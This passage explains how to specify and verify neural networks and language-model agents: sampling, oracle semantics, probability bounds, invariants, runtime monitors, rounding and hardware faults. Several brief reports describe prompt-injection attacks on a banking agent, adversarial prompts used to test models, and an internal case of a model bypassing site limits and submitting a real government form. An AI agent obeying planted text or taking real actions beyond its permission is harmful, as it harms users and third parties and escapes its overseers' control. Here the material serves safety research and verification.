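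This is much less promising for generated text, because the lead would have to exceed 2d at every one of hundreds of tokens. The replies about Feynman diverged at a token where it didn't. Murray's error bounds were also too wide to certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which many language-model servers use. For these models, the practical course is to make the server deterministic, so that R(x) has one member and two-run properties regain their usual meaning.

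Anyone who tests a two-run property on a live server has to allow for variation between calls. Suppose an auditor changes the customer's name in 1,319 requests and 40 answers change. The name may have caused few of those changes, since load alone changed 33 of 1,319 answers in Xin and colleagues' experiment. The auditor also needs to send the original requests twice, count the answers that differ, and compare that count with the 40.

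The two copies should also go in separate batches. Zhao and colleagues call an operation position-invariant if reordering the rows of a batch only reorders the results in the same way. Swapping two identical rows leaves the batch unchanged, so a position-invariant operation must give them equal results. Most of the standard operations they list are position-invariant but not batch-invariant. An auditor who sends both copies in the same batch may therefore see them agree every time, even if the server gives a different answer an hour later.

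## Models that sample their output

A server that adds numbers in a fixed order may still give two different replies to the same prompt, because many services deliberately choose each token at random. The network computes the same scores from the same input, and a separate program, the decoder, turns those scores into a token.

Suppose the shop now uses a language model to answer refund requests. For one request, the next token must be "approve", "reject" or "escalate" (which passes the case to a person), and the model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The decoder raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by the total, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It picks "approve" if u is below 0.665, "reject" if u is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "escalate" otherwise.

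Whoever runs the server can change these probabilities. One setting, the temperature T, divides every score before the first step:

| Temperature | approve | reject | escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing "approve" approaches 1, which amounts to switching sampling off. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With T at 1 and top-p at 0.9, the decoder drops "escalate" because the other two tokens have a combined probability of 0.91. It then rescales the probabilities of those two to 73.1 and 26.9 per cent. A model file usually stores only the network, so a verifier cannot get these settings from it.

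### Two functions for one model

There are two ways to treat a sampling model as a pure function, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows the same model call written both ways.

A model that samples its output can be specified as a pure function that returns the whole distribution. For the request x, P(x) is the list 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 on every call. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model this way, as a function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are about 10^94 possible replies of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so no program could print the distribution over whole replies.

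P does not specify which reply the customer received or how two replies are related. P(x) is the same list whether the server draws a new reply for each call or stores its first reply and reuses it. In the first case, two calls on this request give different decisions 49 per cent of the time, while in the second they always give the same decision.

The second way makes the random number an input. Let g(x, u) be the token that the decoder picks for the request x and the number u, so that g(x, 0.3) is "approve" and g(x, 0.7) is "reject". The two outputs don't contradict each other because they come from different inputs. A specification has to give each call its own u, because using g(x, u) for both calls would imply that the two replies always match.

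The function g leaves out where u comes from. The 66.5 per cent depends both on g and on u being equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In practice u comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Even with the same seed, the reply can change if rounding shifts the probabilities. Suppose u is 0.6652 and a different batch lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.66524 to 0.66519. The reply then changes from "approve" to "reject". Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove this variation when another company runs the server.

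### An interpreter that takes its replies as an argument

Garby and colleagues apply the second approach to whole agents in their language, LLMbda. An agent program makes many requests, so a single random number isn't enough. Their Lean interpreter therefore takes an oracle function o as an extra argument, where o(i, c) is the model's reply to the i-th request of the run if the conversation so far is c.

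The counter i matters when a program sends the model the same conversation twice. This can happen in LLMbda because one instruction copies the conversation, runs part of the program on the copy and then discards the copy. Without i, the oracle would have to return the same output both times. With i, o(0, c) can be "approve" and o(1, c) can be "reject", and the interpreter is still a pure function.

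Lean lets a programmer attach outside code to a constant. Garby and colleagues attach code that, when the program runs, sends the conversation to a language model over the network and returns its answer, instead of looking up the reply in a table. In the proofs, the constant is a fixed function about which nothing else is known, so any theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for this constant.

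A network request isn't a function, but treating it as one is harmless within a single run. The interpreter looks up each i only once, so whatever replies arrive, some oracle contains them all, including the error message that becomes the reply if the network fails. Lean can also prove that the interpreter gives the same result twice with the same program and the live oracle, because both sides of the equation are the same expression, but two actual runs may differ.

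A theorem about every oracle doesn't give the probability of a result, so LLMbda has a second definition, the probabilistic semantics. For each list of replies that a run could receive, it multiplies the replies' probabilities, then adds up the products of all lists that lead to the same result. For example, a program might ask the model about the refund request twice and report whether the answers match. Three lists give a match, so the probability of a match is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 51 per cent.

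Running the interpreter on a randomly drawn oracle gives these same probabilities, by the correctness theorem described earlier. Each entry o(i, c) is an independent draw from the model's distribution for the conversation c. In the example, the oracles with o(0, c) = o(1, c) have total probability 51 per cent, by the same sum. An oracle has infinitely many entries, but a program can draw each one when the interpreter needs it. The theorem also covers programs that may run forever. If a program loops forever whenever the first reply is "escalate", the probabilities of its results add to 0.91, and the missing 0.09 is the probability that it never stops.

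Applying the result to a real service requires an assumption that Lean can't check. Replies have to follow the modelled distribution, which depends only on the conversation, and every entry has to be an independent draw. If the service uses the same seed for every request, the two answers always match instead of matching 51 per cent of the time. If the provider replaces the model between the two requests, the draws come from different distributions.

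Garby and colleagues' main security theorem holds whatever distribution the model samples from, even if the model obeys an attacker. Programs in LLMbda label data as secret or untrusted, and the interpreter carries the labels along. If a program always stops, the theorem guarantees that an observer sees the same distribution of results from any two starting states that differ only in data the observer isn't allowed to see. But LLMbda also lets a program mark untrusted data as trusted, which explains the only successful attacks in their test of a banking agent, 2 in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file that the attacker had rewritten, and the agent marked the file as trusted.

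### Every reply or most replies

A contract for a sampled model can require that every possible reply satisfies some condition, or only that a reply satisfies it with probability at least p.

The first kind of contract, which covers every possible output, is usually false for the model by itself. In real arithmetic, every token has a probability above zero because e raised to any score is positive. Every string of tokens therefore has a probability above zero too, and the contract fails if even one string breaks the condition. Nazeri and colleagues make the same point about harmful replies, whose probability is rarely exactly zero even after safety training.

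Restricting the decoder can make such a contract true, but the guarantee may be fragile. With top-p at 0.90, the refund model never returns "escalate". At 0.91 it can, because the probabilities of the other two tokens total 0.90997. Putting the restriction in the program around the model is safer. If the shop's code treats anything other than "approve" or "reject" as "escalate", the result is always one of those three decisions, whatever the model writes. This guarantee needs no assumption about the random numbers and doesn't weaken as the number of calls grows.

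No such code can guarantee that the decision is right. For requirements like that, the best available contract states a probability, which somebody has to establish.

### Computing the probability with BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a reply to a given prompt passes a test. The test can be any program that always gives the same result for the same complete reply. BEAVER repeatedly runs the model on the most probable partial reply to get its possible continuations, and applies the test to each reply once it is complete.

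Their worked example asks a toy model for a command that lists all the files in a directory. A reply fails if it contains "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". In the first run, the model starts its reply with "ls" with probability 0.60, with "echo" 0.15 and with "rm" 0.12. The other 0.13 is split between "chmod", "cat" and an empty reply. BEAVER then extends "ls", and so on, until no unresolved reply has a probability above 0.08. This takes eight runs of the model:

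- Three complete replies pass: "ls -la" (0.30), "ls" (0.18) and "echo ~" (0.10), a total of 0.58.
- One complete reply fails: "rm -rf /home" (0.09).
- Unresolved replies make up the remaining 0.33.

The probability of passing is therefore at least 0.58, if every unresolved reply fails, and at most 0.91, if they all pass. The bounds are wider if the search stops early, but they still hold, because extending a partial reply only divides its probability among its continuations. When nothing written later can undo a failure, as in this test, BEAVER can also reject "rm" and "chmod" as soon as they appear, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that starts from nothing and extends one partial reply per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs.

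The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. The prompts combined a request with instructions that pressed the model to misbehave. A reply failed if it leaked a real email address, completed a program with an insecure line, or contained text that a toxicity classifier flagged. A prompt counted as risky if its probability of passing was certainly below 0.9, safe if it was certainly at least 0.9, and open if the bounds allowed either. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts.

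| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The BEAVER paper tests its verifier against one built for comparison that samples whole replies and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it finds. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. Sampling wastes effort because it keeps finding the same likely replies. The method of Nazeri and colleagues bounds the probability of harm only from below, so it can prove a prompt risky but never safe.

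A prompt for code or toxic text took about two minutes, with 32 prompts in progress at once. These replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the email replies at most 16. The number of partial replies to explore grows quickly with length, which is the main obstacle to using BEAVER on ordinary conversations. Greater precision takes more computation. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the open prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the model runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities, so customers who only receive text can't use it.

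The bounds apply only to the P they were computed for, which depends on the sampling settings. Wadhwa and colleagues used temperature 1 with no tokens removed, but many services use other settings. When they repeated the code task for Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7 and tighter limits on which tokens could be sampled, 142 of the 300 verdicts changed, mostly from open to safe. A team should therefore run BEAVER with the settings it deploys. Even with identical settings, two runs disagreed on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the probabilities from the server varied slightly. The soundness proof assumes that P is a fixed function, which was only approximately true on that server.

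### A thousand calls

If each call passes with probability 0.999 and the calls are independent, the probability that 1,000 calls all pass is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule. With a failure rate of ε per step, the chance that N steps all succeed is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For a 99 per cent chance of no failure in 1,000 calls, the failure rate has to be about one in 100,000.

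BEAVER's results are far from this range. A prompt that it proves safe may still fail one time in ten. If it does, ten such calls all pass only about 35 per cent of the time. Proving a pass rate of 0.999 would require the failed and unresolved replies to have a total probability of at most 0.001. For Qwen3-4B, the total probability of the unresolved replies alone averaged more than 0.2 on code and toxic text.

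Ordinary testing has a similar limit. If a team makes 1,000 test calls and sees no failures, the standard method that Nazeri and colleagues describe gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.0037, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the chance of another 1,000 calls without a failure is only 2.5 per cent, so 1,000 clean tests give rather little assurance about the next 1,000 calls.

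Multiplying the per-call probabilities doesn't always require independence. The chance that all calls pass is the chance that the first passes, times the chance that the second passes given that the first did, and so on. If the model passes with probability at least 0.999 on *every* prompt that could arise, and each call uses fresh random numbers, then each factor is at least 0.999. The chance that 1,000 calls all pass is then at least about 0.37, even if later prompts contain earlier replies.

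A figure of 0.999 is much weaker if it is only an average over prompts. The model might always fail on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A customer who repeats one of the good prompts 1,000 times then sees no failures, while a customer who sends each prompt once is certain to see a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each prompt its own failure probability pᵢ. The chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of the factors (1 − pᵢ). The paper reports that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the largest pᵢ, which a small test may not include.

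Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance that all of them succeed. If two steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, both succeed 81 per cent of the time when they are independent, 90 per cent when they always fail together, and 80 per cent when they never fail together. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster over long tasks than independent errors would predict, and concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. That explanation can't be complete, because positive correlation makes a run without errors more likely. For reliability to fall faster, the failure rate itself must rise during the run.

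*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs of artificial tasks to 0.44 in the last third. The models were small or old, so these accuracy levels are out of date, but the decline shows why a per-step rate measured on short tasks can't simply be extrapolated to long ones.

One cause is that a mistake becomes part of later prompts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The first error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but no response removed the error. Since the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover.

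Sampling each step several times and taking a vote can make long runs reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the system samples answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes, and the k it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right 90 per cent of the time. The wrong answer then wins a given step with a probability of about (1/9)^k. For at least a 90 per cent chance of no errors, 1,000 steps need k = 5 and a million steps need k = 8.

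This calculation assumes that the votes are independent and that the right answer is the more likely one at every step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which also uses voting, justifies assuming independence by its use of different random seeds and temperatures, though it later examines what happens when votes are not independent. Different seeds make the draws for one prompt independent, but they don't change the model's output probabilities for that prompt. Suppose a model is always wrong on one prompt in ten and always right on the rest. If its errors were independent at that average rate of 10 per cent, a majority of three votes would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Instead, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent of prompts, however many votes there are.

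## State, effects and costs a function does not show

Mistakes can build up over a long run because each prompt contains text from earlier calls. The function f has no memory of its own, so whatever carries over from one call to the next has to be stored somewhere else, and a specification that mentions only f(x) leaves it out. The usual repair is to make the remembered information, the state s, an argument, and to return the new state s′ with the output y:

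F(x, s) = (y, s′)

The *Stateful computations* page in the documentation for JAX, a Python library for programming neural networks, uses a counter to show how to make a function's state explicit. The ordinary version stores a number and returns 1, 2 and 3 on three identical calls. The rewritten version takes the current number n as an argument and returns n + 1 as both the output and the new state. The caller keeps the state and passes it to the next call.

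A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps some numbers, its hidden state, between items. Here is one with a single hidden number h, which is also its output:

h′ = max(x + 0.5h, 0)

If h starts at 0 and the input is 1 three times, the outputs are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. These outputs contradict each other if they are all values of f(1), like the scores 0.49 and 0.51 earlier, but not if they are values of F(1, 0), F(1, 1) and F(1, 1.5), because those calls have different arguments.

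In a conversation with a language model, the state is the text so far. When a customer writes "Yes" to a shop's chatbot, the shop's program sends the model the whole conversation c followed by the new message, then adds the reply to get c′. "Yes" can lead to a refund in one conversation and a cancelled order in another, but the model is still a function of c, the message and the random numbers.

### State that is missing or out of date

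Passing the state in works only if the arguments include everything that affects the output. JAX's *The Sharp Bits* gives an example in which a function adds a global variable g to its input. JAX compiles the function on its first call, when g is 0. After the program sets g to 10, an input of 5 still gives 5, because the compiled version contains the old value. An input of 4 in a different array shape then gives 14, because the new shape makes JAX run the Python code again and read the new g. The output therefore depends on when the function was compiled. State that a function creates and uses only internally does not cause this problem.

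Before calling the model, the shop's program might look up the refund policy and add it to the prompt. The call is then f(x, d), where d is the retrieved text, so the model can give different answers before and after a policy change without contradicting the assumption that it is a function. But a theorem that the model approves only requests that d allows does not guarantee that the current policy allows them. If the shop cut the refund period from 30 days to 14 this morning and the search index still holds yesterday's text, the model can approve a refund for a 20-day-old purchase without violating the theorem. The same problem arises with live data, such as a stock level that changes after the program reads it but before it acts. Proving a claim about the actual policy or stock level requires assuming that the copy is still current when the program acts.

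If weights change during use, the function can also take them as an argument and return the updated values, as in F(x, θ) = (y, θ′), but most verifiers work with fixed weights. Suppose a model computes y = θx for x between 0 and 1, and its contract requires y to be at most 1. It starts with θ = 0.9 and may add 0.05 to θ after each call. The contract holds for the first three calls, but the fourth can return 1.05. The proof for θ = 0.9 was correct but does not cover θ = 1.05. Here the program could cap θ at 1 after every update, but nobody knows such a simple cap for a large network. The practical choice is therefore to freeze the weights or to verify each new set before using it, as with a new release.

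### The loop around the model

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out actions that the model's replies ask for. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as a state machine. The state S has five parts: the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved material, the available tools, and the environment E, which includes files, databases and the clock. In their example, a customer-support agent resolves a refund dispute. Each round has four steps:

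1. The program builds a prompt from S, and the model returns a text Y.
2. The program parses Y into an action A, such as looking up an order.
3. A tool carries out A in the environment E and returns an observation O, such as the order's details.
4. The program computes the next state from S, Y, A and O.

With the prompt, weights, random numbers and computing environment fixed, step 1 is a function, and calling it changes nothing outside the model. The effects come from the program and its tools, so if Y contains the text "issue_refund A173", no money moves until step 3.

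Step 3 can't be a pure function of A, since a refund changes the shop's database. State passing makes the change visible if the tool returns the pair (O, E′), the observation and the new environment. Step 4 also needs an extra input, because S, Y, A and O don't determine the next state, which includes the clock and the database that other customers and staff change in the meantime. Hydari and Iqbal's formulas leave these outside events implicit. A proof has to include them explicitly and either hold for all of them or assume something about them.

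The difference between the model and the tool matters when a call fails. The program can safely call the model again if the connection drops before a reply arrives. But if the connection drops after a refund has gone through and before the confirmation arrives, calling the tool again may refund the customer twice. Programmers usually avoid this by giving each payment a unique number, so that the tool ignores a repeat.

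Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action with minimal real-world impact, one of which was its model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

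### From one call to every call

A contract for one call can support a claim about every call if someone finds an invariant, a condition on the state that is true at the start and stays true after every step, like the one in the proof about the car. For the recurrent network above, suppose every input lies between 0 and 1. The condition "h is between 0 and 2" holds at the start, where h is 0. If it holds before a step, then h′ is at most 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and can't be negative, so the condition holds after the step. The output therefore never exceeds 2, however long the sequence.

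A neural network verifier can check the step because the step has the standard form. D is the set of pairs (x, h) with x between 0 and 1 and h between 0 and 2, and S is the set of new states between 0 and 2. Alternatively, verifying a chain of three copies of the network proves that the output is at most 1.75, but only for the first three items.

The condition "h is at most 1.5" would not work as an invariant. It is true after two items, but the next step can raise h to 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. When a verifier rejects a step, the fault may therefore be in the invariant rather than the network.

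Without an invariant, a run can fail even though every call meets its contract. Suppose the shop's contract limits each refund to the price of the order. A customer who paid £80 writes twice, and the model approves an £80 refund each time. Both calls meet the contract, but the shop has refunded £160.

The contract does not include the amount the shop has already refunded. Let r be the total refunded so far, P the price and a the new refund. The stronger contract a ≤ P − r preserves the invariant r ≤ P, because the new total r + a is then at most P. With r as part of the state, the second call may approve only £0. The program must read and update r in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the program handling the two messages at the same time can both read r = 0 and both pay the refund.

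*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that text planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into tool calls that are ordinary individually but harmful as a sequence. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to the trace, the whole record of an agent's tool calls. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, and a monitor can halt the run at the first action that breaks a guarantee. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves by induction over execution steps that an entire run complies with its rules.

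Monitors work well for rules such as "the total refund never exceeds the price", because every violation happens at a specific action. They can't enforce "every customer eventually gets an answer" in the same way. However long a customer has waited, the answer might still come, so no moment in the run shows a violation. A monitor can check the rule if it includes a deadline, such as "within two days".

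### Safe for unlimited time, with rounding

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) combines an invariant with the rounding errors of the deployed model. Its introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. The robot chooses a speed v towards the wall and keeps it for at most T seconds, until the next decision. It can't reverse, so the rule allows any v ≥ 0 with T × v ≤ p. Over the real numbers, any controller that obeys this rule preserves the invariant p ≥ 0, so the robot never enters the wall.

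One controller they use, with T = 1, is equivalent to v = 10p / (p + 10). This never exceeds p, so it obeys the rule. At p = 0.1 it gives v ≈ 0.099, which uses almost all the remaining distance. If rounding or the motor adds 0.002 to the speed, the robot hits the wall. A more cautious controller doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can't back away and small errors can push it to p = 0 however early it brakes. At that point the rule allows only a speed of 0, and any positive error causes a collision.

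So the fault is in the rule. Teuber and colleagues call a rule robust if, in every state that the invariant allows, it permits at least one action that is safe for all errors within their limits. They express this as a game in which one player picks the action and an opponent picks the errors. The one-way rule is not robust, but a rule that lets the robot reverse is robust if the speed errors are small enough.

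Robustness shows only that a safe action exists. The controller also has to choose one every time. Teuber and colleagues lowered the speed of their controller by 0.5, to v = 10p / (p + 10) − 0.5, and proved it safe when the distance reading and the speed can each be wrong by up to 0.25. The argument for the near wall is short:

1. Let q be the distance reading, so q ≤ p + 0.25.
2. For every possible reading, 10q / (q + 10) ≤ q.
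3. The actual speed is therefore at most q − 0.5 + 0.25, which is at most p.
4. In one second the robot covers at most the distance p, so it doesn't hit the wall.

The 0.5 covers the two errors exactly.

A program called Daisy then picks number formats that keep the worst rounding error within the limit. A version with 32-bit fixed-point numbers had an error of at most 0.00000537 and needed 68 clock cycles per decision. When an error of up to 0.25 was allowed, formats of at most 17 bits were enough, and a decision took 30 cycles. But the 0.25 has to cover motor error as well as rounding error. If rounding uses all of it, the proof holds only if the motor always reaches exactly the requested speed.

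The method was also applied to networks for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance behind another, and for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The table compares the time to verify each network with and without errors, and gives the time the finished circuit takes per decision.

| Network | Exact arithmetic | With errors | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 567 |
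| Cruise control, three choices | 59 s | 1 min | 579 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 655 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 656 |

Allowing for errors was practical, and it exposed a fault in an earlier proof. The published rule for cruise control let the car approach as long as braking with maximum force would just avoid a crash. This is safe only if the brakes deliver exactly that force, so Teuber and colleagues had to revise the rule and prove it again.

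Three of the four networks output a choice from a short list, and an arbitrarily small error can flip that choice near a decision boundary. The proof requires both choices to be safe wherever a flip is possible, which is easier to satisfy than requiring the choice to stay the same.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it depends on a human-made model of the car or aircraft and a rule already proved safe in that model. It covers only the networks in the table. The aircraft system has other networks, and the full set is unsafe.

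### Deadlines

The robot's proof assumes that a new decision arrives within T seconds, which is not a property of f. Suppose the robot is 10 metres from the wall and the slower controller chooses 4.5 metres per second. If the program hangs and the next decision arrives after 3 seconds instead of 1, the robot would travel 13.5 metres in that time and hit the wall, even though every output met its contract.

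The type ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ does not include running time, and two programs that compute the same f can take very different times. A specification can add the running time t as another output and require t ≤ T for every permitted input. The bound has to cover the total time for the sensor, the network and the motor command.

The circuits of Teuber and colleagues can easily meet a deadline. At 100 million cycles per second, 567 cycles take less than 6 millionths of a second, though the cycle counts come from the tool that generates the circuit, not from timing a chip. A language model's time depends on how busy the server is and on the length of its reply, which the prompt doesn't fix. The program around the model can limit the number of tokens, or it can stop waiting at the deadline and use a fallback action. The second option guarantees an action on time even if the model never returns.

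The fallback has to meet the contract too. If the robot's actual speed can differ from its command by 0.25 metres per second, a robot that is told to stop when it is 0.1 metres from the wall may still hit it within a second. Reversing slowly is a safe fallback near the wall.

### Energy, memory and timing leaks

A specification can include energy as state. Let b be the energy left in a drone's battery and k the energy that one step uses, including the model call, so that b′ = b − k. Suppose the drone needs 20,000 joules to land and each step uses at most 50. If it continues its task only while b is at least 20,050, the invariant b ≥ 20,000 holds until it starts to land. The proof is simple, but the 50-joule bound is hard to justify because energy use depends on the chip, its temperature and sometimes the input, and no theorem about f can establish the bound.

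Memory limits break a different condition of purity, that the operation always returns a result. A function of the conversation is defined for text of any length, but a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens. If the limit is 8,000 and each exchange adds up to 600, the program can guarantee 13 exchanges but not a fourteenth. A specification can restrict D to conversations within the limit and make "the conversation is at most 8,000 tokens long" an invariant, which the program preserves by deleting the oldest messages. Deleting them may break another contract. If the customer gave the order number in the first message and that message is deleted, a rule that requires the order number to be in the prompt no longer applies.

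The time and energy a program uses can also reveal information about the input that the output does not. In the small network that returns the larger of two numbers, the inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) both give 5, so the output doesn't show which number came first. The hidden units are 0, 5 and 0 for (3, 5) and 2, 3 and 0 for (5, 3). Some programs save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Such a program does one multiplication in the last layer for (3, 5) and two for (5, 3), so anyone who can time it precisely enough learns the order. No theorem about f covers this leak, because f gives both inputs the same value.

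The missing requirement relates two runs of the program. If their inputs differ only in what should stay secret, their running times must be equal. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query refer to values inside a network, so a user could search for two such inputs that produce different numbers of non-zero units. This search would detect only the leak caused by skipping zeros. A program that never skips zeros avoids that leak but runs more slowly.

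Stored results can also leak information. A server replies sooner when it can reuse its work on the start of a prompt, so a fast reply may show that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The deterministic servers described earlier don't prevent this, because they guarantee the scores and tokens but not when they arrive.

### Hardware faults

A proof about f also assumes that the machine stores the weights correctly, but a memory fault can flip a bit. The 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. Flipping the lowest digit of the number 1 gives about 1.00000012, which is no worse than rounding. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 1 gives infinity. If this happens to the output weight on h₁ in the small network, the output is infinity whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, and NaN otherwise, because zero times infinity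 is undefined.

A specification can include faults by replacing f with a family of functions, one for each fault in a chosen set, and requiring the property to hold for all of them. If the set contains every single-bit flip in the weights, the antibiotic-dosing network, with 9,089 parameters of 32 bits each, has 290,848 faulty versions. At one minute per version, a verifier would need about 200 days. Many versions would fail because of flips in exponent bits, and the set leaves out errors in the arithmetic.

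It is often easier to check the output while the system runs. The car's program could accept the network's output c only if |c + 2x − y| < 1.25, and otherwise use y − 2x, which always meets the contract. The system proof then holds for any network, including one with corrupted weights or large rounding errors. This check also rejects NaN, which would pass a check that only rejected outputs when |c + 2x − y| ≥ 1.25.

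Teuber and colleagues mention VeriPhy, a tool that builds a guard with a fallback of this kind, and point out that its guarantees apply around the controller, not to the controller itself. Faults can affect the guard too, but it is only a few lines long and can run on a separate chip. The guard works only for contracts that a program can check from a single input and output, which excludes robustness because that also depends on the outputs the model would give for nearby inputs it never received.
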